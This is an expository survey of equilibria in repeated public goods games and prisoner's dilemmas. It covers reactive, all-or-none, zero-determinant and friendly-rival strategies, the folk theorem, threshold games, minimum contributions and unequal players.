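The theorem of Lesigang and colleagues gives matching limits for defectors. When the games are separate, a defecting player can reciprocate at most 20% of contributions in the first game and 33% in the second. A defecting player who links the games can reciprocate up to 40% in the first after the other player contributed in both, provided they never reciprocate in the second. The average return is then 5 × 0.4 = 2, which equals the cost of contributing in both games. Linking the games allows more kinds of both defecting and cooperative equilibria.

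### A game that isn't additive

The prisoner's dilemma in Axelrod's tournaments, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, is not additive, and a fourth kind of strategy can pass a weaker test there. *Reactive Strategies* uses this test, which compares fully random reactive strategies only with each other and with the two that always take the same action. If both players use p = 5/6 and q = 1/3, each contributes in two thirds of rounds and earns about 2.56. Against such a player, the payoff from contributing at random in a fixed share of rounds is a curve that peaks at exactly two thirds, so the pair passes.

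But a player who alternates between contributing and defecting does better, averaging 2.67 per round. When they contribute, the opponent has just seen a defection and cooperates a third of the time, so they average 1. When they defect, the opponent has just seen a contribution and cooperates five sixths of the time, so they average about 4.33. The comparison left out players who, like this one, respond to their own last move.

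### Which of them are subgame perfect?

The discount factor δ makes the accounting even simpler. Suppose Ann contributes in some round against a player with strategy (p, q). The contribution costs her k now and raises the chance that Bob contributes in the next round by p − q, which is worth δb(p − q). It has no effect on any later round, because Bob will then be reacting to something more recent. Her net gain is therefore

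δb(p − q) − k,

and it is the same after every history.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players only have to respond correctly to this number along the path of play. If it is negative, they must always defect on that path, so they open with defection and have q = 0. If it is positive, they must always contribute, so they open with cooperation and have p = 1. If it is zero, any play is optimal. These are the same three families as before, with k/(δb) in place of k/b.

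Subgame perfection extends the requirement to every history. If the net gain is negative, Ann must defect whatever Bob did last, so p and q are both 0 and the strategy is ALLD. If it is positive, she must contribute whatever he did last, so p and q are both 1. But then p − q = 0 and the net gain is −k, which contradicts the assumption that it was positive. The only other possibility is a net gain of exactly zero. So a strictly reactive strategy is subgame perfect against itself only if it is ALLD or lies on the line

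δb(p − q) = k.

Pairs of different strategies add only the case where the two players are at different points on the line. If Bob's strategy is off the line, Ann must do the same thing after every history, so Bob must always defect, and therefore so must Ann.

With r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9, the line is p − q = 0.278, and the families change as follows.

| Family | Nash equilibria | Subgame perfect equilibria |
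|---|---|---|
| Defecting | q = 0 and p ≤ 0.278 | ALLD, and p = 0.278 with q = 0 |
| Cooperative | p = 1 and q ≤ 0.722 | p = 1 with q = 0.722 |
| Equalizer | p − q = 0.278 | All of them |

Two generous tit-for-tat players who forgive half of all defections are in a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame perfect one. If Bob defects, Ann's strategy is to defect half the time. Contributing would cost her 0.2 and raise his chance of contributing next by 0.5, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. She therefore does better to forgive every time, and if Bob knows that she will, he has no reason to contribute.

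Most defecting equilibria fail for the opposite reason. A player with p = 0.1 and q = 0 is supposed to reward a tenth of contributions. Rewarding one would lose the player 0.2 and gain back only 0.072, so the player should defect even after an unexpected contribution.

Each strategy on the line is subgame perfect for only one discount factor, δ = k/(b(p − q)), so only ALLD remains subgame perfect when δ changes. Kalai and colleagues found the same for pure strategies. They also found that, in games where a single round has several Nash equilibria, if both players use reactive strategies that stay subgame perfect when either discount factor changes a little, then under fairly general conditions they play one of the single-round equilibria in every round.

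There is more room for cooperation if players can contribute any fraction of the full amount and see exactly how much the other contributed. Kamihigashi and Furusawa (2010), in *Global Dynamics in Repeated Games with Additively Separable Payoffs*, study subgame perfect equilibria in which each player's contribution depends only on the other's last one. They use the same accounting, combining an action's immediate cost with the discounted value of the reply into what they call an effective payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only such equilibrium when δ is below k/b. Above that value there are many, because a player has to be indifferent only between the amounts they might contribute under their own strategy.

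In some of these equilibria, cooperation builds up gradually. With r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9, players who start by contributing nothing could contribute 72% of the full amount in the next round, then 92%, then 98%, approaching 100%. If one player falls slightly short, the other falls short by less, whereas a trigger strategy would end cooperation. Kamihigashi and Furusawa also show that the equilibria are the same whether the players move simultaneously or take turns. But the results depend heavily on additive payoffs. They cite two 1986 papers, by William Stanford and Arthur Robson, which show that in certain duopolies without additive payoffs the only equilibrium of this kind is trivial.

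### What mistakes change

Execution errors have much the same effect as subgame perfection, even when payoffs are long-run averages. With an error rate of ε, contributions and defections both keep occurring, so players have to respond well to both. In a defecting equilibrium, a player whose strategy rewards some contributions would now have to do so at a loss. Only ALLD and the equalizers remain equilibria, and the equalizers must satisfy (1 − 2ε)(p − q) = k/b. With r = 1.6 and errors in 1% of moves, p − q is about 0.255, compared with 0.25 without errors.

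When players make errors, though, the cooperative strategies only narrowly miss being equilibria. Suppose both players intend to forgive half of all defections. With 1% errors, each contributes in about 98% of rounds. A player who instead tried to contribute every time would gain only about 0.002 a round, while full cooperation pays 0.6. A search for exact equilibria would therefore exclude this strategy, even though a real player might have almost no reason to abandon it.

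### Groups of more than two

In a larger group, a strictly reactive player can respond in many ways to the number of others who contributed. The two-player argument carries over if the player's chance of contributing rises linearly with that number. The derivation below starts from the payoffs and is not a published theorem, so every step is shown.

Suppose that if j of the other n − 1 players contributed in the last round, a player contributes with probability

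q + mj/(n − 1).

The chance of contributing is q if none of the others contributed and p if all of them did, so the slope m is again p − q. With two players, every strictly reactive strategy has this form.

**How the others respond.** Ann may use any strategy, while the other n − 1 players all use the one above. Let x be the share of rounds in which she contributes in the long run, and let y be the average share among the others. Each of them responds to Ann and to n − 2 players like themselves, so

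y = q + m[x + (n − 2)y]/(n − 1),

which gives

y = [(n − 1)q + mx]/[(n − 1) − m(n − 2)].

The response is linear, so only the averages matter. Ann cannot change y by timing her contributions differently or by watching what the others do.

**What a contribution is worth to Ann.** Her average payoff is

(rc/n)(n − 1)y − (c − rc/n)x.

Since y rises in a straight line with x, so does this payoff, or else it falls in a straight line or stays flat. For each contribution that Ann makes, the others make a total of

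(n − 1)m/[(n − 1) − m(n − 2)]

extra contributions. Part of that total comes from players who respond to her directly, and the rest from players who respond to one another. With three players and m = 0.5, her contribution leads on average to 0.5 contributions in the next round, 0.125 in the round after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.67.

**When contributing doesn't pay.** The net cost of a contribution to Ann is K = n/r − 1 times what she gains when someone else contributes, so she needs K contributions in return to break even. She has no reason to contribute if the total above is at most K, which simplifies to

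m ≤ K(n − 1)/[(n − 1) + K(n − 2)].

Call the right-hand side m*. With two players it equals K, which is the same as k/b.

If m is below m*, Ann does best by never contributing, and players who all use the same strategy never contribute in the long run only if q = 0. If m is above m*, she does best by always contributing, and players who all use the same strategy do so only if p = 1. If m equals m*, she earns the same whatever she does. The equilibria therefore fall into the same three families as in the two-player game, with m* in place of k/b.

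With three players and r = 1.4, K is about 1.14 and m* is about 0.73. A group can therefore remain in a defecting equilibrium even though each member would contribute 73% of the time if both of the others had just contributed. With the same r, m* is 0.43 for two players and 0.95 for ten, because each member of the larger group gets back so little of any one contribution. In the farmers' irrigation project, where r is 3.2, m* is 0.21.

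Earlier work on zero-determinant strategies confirms the threshold. The linear strategies above are examples of these strategies, which let a player make the others' average payoff a linear function of the player's own payoff, whatever the others do. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, the slope of this line is the change in the others' average payoff when the player's own payoff changes by 1. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) examines which of these strategies are Nash equilibria in groups.

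For n = 5 and r = 2, the formula above gives m* = 12/17, or about 0.71. When q = 0, m = 0 corresponds to a payoff slope of 3/8, and m = 12/17 to a slope of 3/4. The slope of 3/4 is also the boundary in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019), where strategies that earn nothing against themselves are Nash equilibria for slopes from 3/8 to 3/4, and fully cooperative strategies are equilibria for slopes from 3/4 to 1.

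Discounting can be added by replacing m with δm, since every round of responses arrives one round later than the contributions that prompted it. A cooperative equilibrium then needs δm ≥ m*, and because m cannot be more than 1, δ must be at least m*. After some algebra, m* can also be written as

(n − r)(n − 1)/[(n − 1)² + (r − 1)],

which is exactly the minimum discount factor in the 2019 paper. The argument about subgame perfection carries over too. A contribution has the same net value after every history, so the only subgame perfect equilibria among these linear strategies are ALLD and those with δm = m*.

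These results don't apply to players whose response is not linear. Suppose three players with r = 1.4 never contribute if neither of the others did and always contribute if both did. If they also contribute half the time after seeing one contribution, their response is linear with m = 1, and universal defection is not an equilibrium, because a single player who kept contributing would eventually get the other two to contribute and then earn 0.4 a round. If they instead defect after seeing one contribution, the other two would keep defecting, since each would see only one contributor. Universal defection is then a Nash equilibrium, even though these players would always reciprocate full cooperation. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* describes strategies more generally, for groups of any size and without assuming linear responses.

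## When everyone must take part, which equilibria compete with lasting defection?

In a compulsory game, lasting defection is always an equilibrium. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, point out that full defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, and ALLD players repeat it whatever has happened. ALLD is therefore subgame perfect for every discount factor δ and every r between 1 and n. More patience or a higher r can add equilibria in which people contribute, but can't remove this one. The added equilibria differ in how much patience they require, whether their threats are credible and how mistakes affect them.

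### Equilibria with one round of memory

Players who share a pure count-based strategy are always in the same state, so two comparisons decide whether it is subgame perfect. When the group is cooperating, a lone defector immediately gains c(1 − r/n) and lowers the count of contributors from n to n − 1. Defecting is profitable unless the group contributes after a count of n and defects after a count of n − 1, so any equilibrium strategy that ever prescribes contributing must include both rules.

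The only remaining choice is how players respond to a round in which nobody contributed. Players who keep defecting are using a count-based version of grim trigger, while those who return to cooperation are using all-or-none (AoN) or a close variant. Along with ALLD, these are the only pure count-based strategies that are subgame perfect over a range of discount factors.

Under grim trigger, a defector gains c(1 − r/n) once and gives up (r − 1)c in every later round. Defecting doesn't pay if

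δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)),

which is about 0.57 for three players with r = 1.4. No strategy can sustain full cooperation among less patient players. A player who always defects gets at least 0 whatever the others do, so no punishment is harsher than permanent defection by everyone. That threat is credible only because universal defection is itself an equilibrium.

Mistakes easily destroy cooperation among grim trigger players. If each of three players errs in 1% of moves, someone defects by accident about once in 33 rounds. The group then defects until all three contribute by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in a million rounds. Accordingly, *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) lists grim trigger with ALLD among the strategies that lead to mutual defection in two-player games with errors.

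### One round of punishment

AoN players recover from a mistake after one round of defection, but such a short punishment deters defection only if cooperation is valuable enough. A defector gains c(1 − r/n) now and loses (r − 1)c in the next round, when nobody contributes. AoN is therefore subgame perfect if

δ(r − 1) ≥ 1 − r/n.

For very patient players this becomes

r ≥ 2n/(n + 1),

the threshold that Chen and colleagues also give. It is 1.5 for three players, which is why AoN failed in the earlier example with r = 1.4. With r = 1.6, defecting gains 0.47 and costs 0.6 a round later, so AoN passes if δ is at least 0.78. In the farmers' irrigation project, defecting saves a farmer $2 and costs $22 in the next season, so even very impatient farmers could sustain cooperation this way.

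The punishment is credible because it asks nobody to make a sacrifice. Suppose Ann defects while Bob and Carla contribute. All three see a count of 2, and all three should defect in the next round. If Bob contributes instead, he loses 0.47 and leaves a count of 1, so the group defects for another round. He does better to defect and let cooperation resume. A tit-for-tat player in the same position would rather forgive, because forgiving restores cooperation sooner. (Ann, Bob and Carla would all gain by agreeing to skip the punishment, but subgame perfection only considers one player changing course at a time.)

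To do this, AoN players have to take their own last move into account. After Ann defects, she has seen both of the others contribute, just as after a round of full cooperation. If she responded only to the others, she would have to contribute in both cases, even though Bob and Carla defect after her defection. Similarly, a player who saw nobody else contribute should return to cooperation if she also defected, but not if she contributed alone. The total number of contributors is enough to tell these cases apart, so nobody needs to know who defected.

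### Longer punishments

When r is too low for AoN, the group can punish for longer. In the version that Hilbe and colleagues studied in 2017, players remember the last L rounds and contribute only if everyone took the same action in each of them. A single defection then leads to L rounds of full defection. For patient players the loss is L(r − 1)c, and the condition becomes

r ≥ (L + 1)n/(Ln + 1).

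This agrees with the general condition that Hilbe and colleagues prove for social dilemmas. Under that condition, L must be at least (B − A)/(A − P), where A is the payoff from full cooperation, B is the payoff of a lone defector and P is the payoff from full defection. In a public goods game, B − A is c(1 − r/n) and A − P is (r − 1)c, which gives the formula above.

The table shows the lowest r at which patient players can sustain cooperation in this way.

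| Players | 1 round of punishment | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| Limit for very large groups | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

With three players and r = 1.4, two rounds of punishment are enough, since the defector gains 0.53 and loses 0.8. As L grows, the threshold falls towards 1 for every group size. (Chen and colleagues found that if players may sit out, they can impose a two-round punishment while remembering only one round.)

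The thresholds rise only slightly with group size. In a very large group, a contributor gets back almost nothing of their own contribution, so a defector saves nearly all of c. But one defection still stops everyone else from contributing, so the defector loses (r − 1)c in each round of punishment. Under the linear reactive strategies in the previous section, one defection does not have this effect, because each player in a large group responds only slightly to a single defector.

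Mistakes make large groups much harder to sustain. If each player errs with probability ε, a round in which all players intend the same action turns out unanimous with probability

u = (1 − ε)ⁿ + εⁿ.

This is true whether they intend to contribute or to defect. AoN players therefore intend to cooperate in a share u of all rounds, and players who punish for L rounds intend to cooperate in a share uᴸ. With errors in 1% of moves, u is 0.98 for two players, 0.90 for ten and 0.37 for a hundred. A hundred players who punish for three rounds would intend to cooperate only about 5% of the time, so an observer would mostly see defection even though every player uses a strategy designed for cooperation.

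Frequent mistakes also weaken the incentive to contribute, since the group may well punish everyone anyway. When one player deliberately defects, the chance of a unanimous round falls by

(1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ − εⁿ⁻¹].

For AoN, the loss of (r − 1)c must be multiplied by this number. With 1% errors, the lowest workable r rises from 1.82 to 1.90 for ten players and from 1.98 to 3.66 for a hundred. For two players, the same calculation raises the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio from 2 to 2.04, which matches the value Hilbe and colleagues found numerically.

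### How special is all-or-none?

Hilbe and colleagues derived these strategies from three properties that a robust cooperative strategy should have. Its users should keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to cooperation within a fixed number of rounds after a mistake, and punish a defector for at least that many rounds. They proved that any strategy with these properties is equivalent to AoN with a punishment of that length.

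The requirement to punish immediately is restrictive, so a further search covered all 65,536 pure strategies that use the last two rounds of a two-player donation game. With 1% errors and benefit-to-cost ratios between 1 and 10, a strategy counted as an equilibrium if it did strictly better against itself than any other strategy in the set did against it. Eleven of these equilibria lead to cooperation. Four are equivalent to AoN, four are equivalent to its two-round version, and three are delayed versions of AoN that wait a round before punishing.

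But the search also found 15 equilibria with mutual defection and eight in which players alternate between rounds of full cooperation and full defection. In a further class, players defect for a long time until a particular sequence of mistakes leads them to cooperate, and they continue until other mistakes end the cooperation. AoN therefore differs from many equally stable strategies in this test by cooperating reliably.

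### Strategies that fix a relation between payoffs

Zero-determinant strategies work without synchronised punishment. A player who uses one ensures that, in the long run,

average payoff of the others = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l,

whatever the others do. Here s is the slope from the previous section, and the baseline l is what everyone earns if they all use the strategy. These strategies need only one round of memory, even in large groups.

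In the public goods game, a player can do this by contributing with probability

q + mj/(n − 1) + wa,

where j is the number of others who contributed in the last round, and a is 1 if the player contributed and 0 if not. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* shows that all one-round zero-determinant strategies for this game have this linear form. The strictly reactive players in the previous section are the case w = 0.

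Let x be the share of rounds in which the player contributes and y the average share among the others. In the long run, x = q + my + wx, so x is a linear function of y. All members receive the same amount from the pool, so their payoffs differ only by what they put in. The player's payoff and the others' average payoff are therefore also linear functions of y, which is why the payoffs lie on a line.

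In their 2014 work, Hilbe and colleagues distinguish several types of these strategies:

- Fair players use s = 1 and earn exactly the average of the others. In proportional tit-for-tat, for example, a player contributes with probability j/(n − 1).
- Extortionate players use l = 0 and a slope between 0 and 1, so the others earn on average only a fraction s of what the player earns.
- Generous players use l = (r − 1)c, the payoff from full cooperation, and a slope between 0 and 1. If payoffs fall below that level, they bear a larger loss than the others do on average.

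Generous players can be in a cooperative Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann abandons the strategy while the other n − 1 players keep it, and each of them ends up d below the payoff from full cooperation. The payoff relation then puts Ann

[(n − 1)s − (n − 2)]d

below it. If the number in brackets is negative, Ann gains by making the others worse off. If it is zero or positive, she could gain only if the others gained too, which is impossible because full cooperation already gives the group its highest total payoff. Generous players are thus in equilibrium if

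s ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1).

The minimum slope is 0.5 for three players and 0.89 for ten. Players with a slope of 0.8 can resist defectors in groups of up to six, but in any larger group a lone defector earns more than each player would earn if all cooperated. For extortionate players the same threshold is a maximum, so they are in a defecting equilibrium if their slope is at most (n − 2)/(n − 1). As groups grow, the range of slopes that gives an equilibrium narrows for generous players and widens for extortionate ones.

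These equilibria have weaker threats than AoN. Since every response is linear, a contribution has the same net value after every history, as for the strictly reactive players in the previous section. A player who strictly prefers to contribute would therefore also prefer to contribute when the strategy calls for punishment. Among zero-determinant strategies, only ALLD and those that leave players indifferent are subgame perfect. For patient players, indifference requires a slope of exactly (n − 2)/(n − 1).

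A single player also has less control over a large group. A player with s = 0 fixes the average payoff of the others, but Hilbe and colleagues showed that one player can do this only if n is at most 2r/(r − 1), which is five players when r = 1.6. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, likewise found that such control requires a small group or a small multiplication factor.

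Players can regain control by forming an alliance whose members agree on the same zero-determinant strategy. In a group of ten with r = 1.6, three allies are enough to fix the average payoff of the other seven. Hilbe and colleagues also proved that once a generous alliance is large enough, the remaining players do best by becoming generous too. Such an alliance could give a group a way out of defection, but they left open how it would form.

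### Friendly rivals

A friendly rival cooperates fully with players who use the same strategy, and no other player can earn more than a friendly rival in the long run. These two properties make it a Nash equilibrium for everyone in a group to be a friendly rival. If one player, Ann, switches to another strategy, her payoff can't exceed any other member's, so it is at most the group average. The group average can't exceed the payoff from full cooperation, so Ann can't gain by switching.

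The argument holds for every r between 1 and n, including values at which AoN fails. But it relies on long-run average payoffs, so it doesn't show how impatient players would behave.

It is hard to find a strategy that never earns less than its co-players and also cooperates with itself when players make mistakes. ALLD players never earn less than anyone else, but they don't cooperate with each other. Tit-for-tat has both properties in a two-player game only if the players never err. In a larger group, if Bob defects after Ann has defected, Carla may not be able to tell whether he is correcting Ann's mistake or exploiting the group. Murase and Baek report that a friendly rival, a strategy with both properties, must remember at least n rounds in a group of n.

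Their own strategy, called CAPRI-n, uses 2n − 1 rounds, which makes five for a group of three. Its users mainly keep track of how many times each player has defected since the last round of full cooperation:

- If everyone contributed in the last round, they contribute.
- If they have defected at least as often as everyone else since full cooperation, they accept punishment by contributing.
- If someone has defected more often than they have, they punish by defecting.
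- If nobody remembers a round of full cooperation, they contribute when all but one of the players contributed in the last round.
- In all other cases they defect.

(The first three rules apply only while the players' numbers of defections over the remembered rounds differ by less than n.)

Suppose Ann defects by mistake in a group of three. In the next round, she contributes while Bob and Carla defect. All three have now defected once, so they go back to contributing. The strategy can correct up to n − 1 mistakes this way. Mistakes that occur every other round take the longest to correct, and players also need to remember the last round of full cooperation, so the strategy uses a memory of 2(n − 1) + 1 rounds.

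If more mistakes occur, the group may start to defect and keep defecting. Three players return to cooperation only after two of them contribute by mistake in the same round. With a 1% error rate, this happens about three times in 10,000 rounds. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends a growing share of the time cooperating, because a collapse requires n mistakes and a recovery only n − 1. But each spell of defection also lasts longer, so even players in a cooperative equilibrium may defect for thousands of rounds.

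### The folk theorem

The repeated game has many equilibria when players are patient enough. By the usual folk theorem, a subgame perfect equilibrium can then give them almost any payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than their guaranteed payoff, which is the most they can secure however the others play. In the public goods game it is 0, because a player can always defect and the others can hold a defector to 0 by defecting too.

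*Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) proves a folk theorem for any number of players who discount the future and use pure strategies with limited memory. The players don't need to communicate or observe a shared random signal, and their strategies don't depend on the date. Limited memory therefore doesn't restrict the equilibrium payoffs much, although the length of memory needed can vary with the payoffs.

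For r above 1, the theorem allows full cooperation, but also many outcomes that are barely better than defection. For example, three players with r = 1.4 could contribute only in every tenth round and agree to defect forever if anyone fails to do so. Each would earn an average of 0.04 a round, compared with 0.4 under full cooperation, yet nobody would have a reason to deviate if δ is at least 0.95. Payoffs can also be very unequal. If Ann contributes in every other round while Bob and Carla always contribute, Ann earns about 0.67 a round and each of the others about 0.17. The same threat could sustain this arrangement if the players are patient enough, since Bob and Carla would get nothing if cooperation ended.

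Universal defection and full cooperation are both equilibria under the theorem, because no player would gain by deviating alone from either one. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach.

With three patient players and r = 1.6, ALLD and AoN are both equilibria. If everyone uses ALLD, each player earns 0, and one who switches to AoN contributes alone every other round and loses 0.23 a round on average. If everyone uses AoN, each player earns 0.6, and one who switches to ALLD earns 0.53. All three players therefore prefer the cooperative equilibrium, but no defector gains by switching to AoN alone. If two defectors switched together, each would earn about 0.03, and the third would then gain by joining them.

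## Under which other contribution rules is lasting defection an equilibrium?

In the compulsory game, lasting defection is an equilibrium because a player loses by contributing alone. It may not be an equilibrium under other rules, where a lone player may gain by contributing or may be able to leave the game.

1. Suppose everyone defects. If no player could gain by switching in a single round, players who keep defecting whatever has happened are in a subgame perfect equilibrium for every discount factor δ.
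2. If some player could gain by switching, compare what each player gets when everyone defects with that player's guaranteed payoff. If any player gets less, no equilibrium ends in lasting defection, because that player could always secure the guaranteed payoff instead.

If everyone gets more than their guaranteed payoff but someone could still gain by switching, defection can last only if the players punish anyone who contributes and are patient enough for the punishment to matter. (A player who gets exactly the guaranteed payoff has nothing to fear from punishment, so a gain in the current round is then enough to rule lasting defection out for every δ below 1.)

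That intermediate case rarely arises in public goods games, because contributions by others normally don't hurt a player. A player who would gain by contributing alone can therefore secure at least that gain whatever the others do, so universal defection gives that player less than the guaranteed payoff. It is then enough to check whether a player does better by switching to contributing alone.

| Rule | Payoff if all defect | Best payoff from switching alone | Is lasting defection an equilibrium? |
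|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 players, c = 1, r = 1.4 | 0 | −0.53 | Yes, for every δ |
| Linear, 3 players, c = 1, r = 3.6 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| Threshold, 4 players, one contributor is enough | 0 | 2 | No |
| Threshold, 4 players, two contributors needed | 0 | −1 | Yes, for every δ |
| Snowdrift game, 2 players | 0 | 1 | No |
| Linear, r = 1.4, fee of 0.1, players may stay away | −0.1 | 0 | No |

### When the first contribution pays for itself

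If r is above n, each contributor gets back more than they put in. With three players and r = 3.6, a contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to every member, including the contributor. Contributing is then best whatever the others do, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

In a threshold game, the group gets the good only if enough members contribute. Suppose there are four players, contributing costs 1, and success gives each player 3. If one contributor is enough, a player facing three defectors gains 2 by contributing, so lasting defection by all four is not an equilibrium. But three of them can still defect forever. If Ann always contributes and the others never do, she gets 2 a round, they get 3, and nobody gains by switching. In another equilibrium, each player contributes with a probability of about 31% in every round, so nobody contributes in about 23% of rounds.

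If the group needs two contributors, a lone contributor loses 1 and gets nothing in return, so universal defection is an equilibrium. This equilibrium depends more on expectations than the one in the linear game, where contributing never raises a player's payoff in a single round. Here a player gains by contributing if it is likely enough that exactly one other player will, which is the case when each of the others contributes with a probability between about 16% and 55%.

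Diminishing returns have the same effect as a threshold of one. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Clearing the road gives each driver 3, minus 2 for a driver who digs alone or 1 each if both dig. Each therefore gets 2 if both dig and 0 if neither does. If only one digs, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. So if one driver refuses to dig, the other does better by digging alone.

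Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, treat the snowdrift game as one of several two-player dilemmas that rank the payoffs differently. In the stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but a lone cooperator gets the worst payoff, so mutual defection is an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They proved that reciprocity can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium in all of these games. The games therefore differ less in whether full cooperation is possible than in what can happen without it. In the snowdrift game, one player can end up doing all the work.

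### Fees, and punishment for contributing

A participation fee does not affect the equilibria if everyone must take part, since players pay it whatever they do. If players can stay away and pay nothing, the fee works like σ, the fixed payoff that a player gets for sitting out a round of an optional game. With a fee of 0.1, members who all defect lose 0.1 a round and would do better to leave. Everyone staying away for good is an equilibrium if a pool needs at least two members, but the group then produces no more than it would under defection. If a club offers its members something worth more than the fee, defectors do better to stay, and universal defection is an equilibrium again.

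The intermediate case requires that players can harm one another. In a two-player game with c = 1 and r = 2.4, a contribution returns 1.2 to each player, so a lone contributor gains 0.2. Suppose players can also punish, as in the three-action donation game, which lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the other player's by 2. Both players defect, and if either does anything else, both punish in the next round and then return to defecting. If either fails to punish, they repeat the punishment round.

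A player who contributes gains 0.2 now and loses 2.5 in the next round, so contributing isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 0.08. In a punishment round, a player who contributes instead gets −1.8 rather than −2.5 but faces another punishment round, so the gain of 0.7 is worthwhile only if it exceeds 2.5δ. For δ of at least 0.28, the two players' strategies therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium in which both defect forever, although each would gain from contributing if the other did not punish it.

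### Choosing how much to contribute

So far players have contributed a fixed amount or nothing. If they can choose the amount in a linear game, each unit still returns only r/n to the person who gives it, so zero remains the only equilibrium of a single round. Small contributions in such a game are no easier for impatient players to sustain than large ones, because halving all contributions halves both what a player saves by stopping and what that player loses when the others stop too.

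*Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) uses this scaling property to characterise the subgame perfect equilibria of such games. If all players are equally productive, they can sustain positive contributions only if δ is at least the minimum given earlier for full cooperation under grim trigger. Below that minimum, lasting defection is their only subgame perfect outcome, however small the contributions they are allowed to make.

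When returns diminish, the first small amount decides the matter. In a model by İriş (2025), in *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game*, a player with income w who contributes g gets

w − g + a ln G,

where G is the group's total contribution and a measures how much the players value the good. When G is close to zero, another unit is worth far more than it costs, so universal defection is not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium of a single round, each of the n players contributes a/n, whereas the group would do best if each contributed a. The lasting failure to worry about in this game is not zero provision but a level far below the best one.

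### A required minimum

One remedy is to require everyone to contribute a minimum amount. In a single round, this helps if the minimum is above what players would contribute anyway. İriş studied how a minimum affects a group that already cooperates beyond it. The players agree on a contribution level that no contract enforces, and if anyone falls short, they all return permanently to the single-round equilibrium. A binding minimum reduces what a player gains by breaking the agreement, because they must still contribute the minimum. But it also makes the punishment milder, because everyone else must still contribute the minimum too.

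With four players and a = 1, each contributes 0.25 in the equilibrium of a single round. Suppose they agree on 0.8 instead. The table gives the payoffs from the formula, leaving out the income w, which is the same in every case.

| Required minimum | Payoff under the agreement | Payoff from breaking it, first round | Payoff afterwards | Lowest δ that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
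| None | 0.36 | 0.88 | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A minimum contribution of 0.5 reduces the gain from defecting by about 0.31, but it also raises the payoff after cooperation breaks down by 0.44 in every round. Players must therefore be more patient to sustain the agreement.

İriş could not determine the sign of the overall effect for utility functions in general. In numerical checks over a wide range of parameters, a minimum between the one-round equilibrium and the agreed level always raised the patience that the agreement required. The checks covered the formula above, with groups of two to a million players, and a family of functions in which the public good can replace private consumption to varying degrees.

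In the linear game, a minimum contribution does not change the lowest δ that sustains cooperation. If players agree on g and must contribute at least m, a player who breaks the agreement gains (g − m)(1 − r/n) once and then loses (g − m)(r − 1) in each later round. Raising m shrinks both by the same proportion. The harm that İriş found therefore comes from the curvature of the payoffs. With diminishing returns, the first units contributed are the most valuable, and a minimum protects those units when cooperation ends.

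The result also assumes that the agreed level is fixed, but players might renegotiate it. In the example, players with δ = 0.5 can no longer sustain 0.8 once the minimum is 0.5, but they can still sustain 0.7, which lowers their payoff only from 0.36 to 0.33. The minimum helps players who cannot agree on any level, raising their payoff from −0.25 to 0.19. İriş makes a similar point about taxes, which fund public goods that citizens would hardly pay for voluntarily.

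### Unequal players

Lasting defection is still an equilibrium when players differ in endowment and productivity, as members of real groups usually do. Suppose player i receives an endowment eᵢ in each round and can contribute any part of it. The group multiplies the contribution by that player's own productivity rᵢ and shares the result equally among all n players. If every productivity lies between 1 and n, each unit contributed returns less than one unit to the contributor, so universal defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) notes that this holds for any distribution of endowments. Inequality does affect which cooperative equilibria exist alongside lasting defection.

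Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, proved that a subgame perfect equilibrium can have everyone contribute their whole endowment in every round if and only if, for each player i with an endowment,

δ × (sum of rⱼeⱼ over the other players)/n ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

The right-hand side is what player i saves per round by contributing nothing, starting now. The sum on the left, without δ, is what player i loses per round when the others stop contributing. That loss starts one round later, which is why δ appears in the condition.

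The table applies the condition to two players. Their endowments come from an experiment in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), and their productivities come from a two-player example by Hauser and colleagues.

| Case | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for full contribution | Total payoff under full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
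| Full equality | 24 and 24 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 76.8 |
| Unequal endowments | 36 and 12 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 76.8 |
| Unequal productivities | 24 and 24 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 76.8 |
| Aligned inequality | 36 and 12 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 84 |
| Misaligned inequality | 36 and 12 | 1.3 and 1.9 | None | 69.6 |

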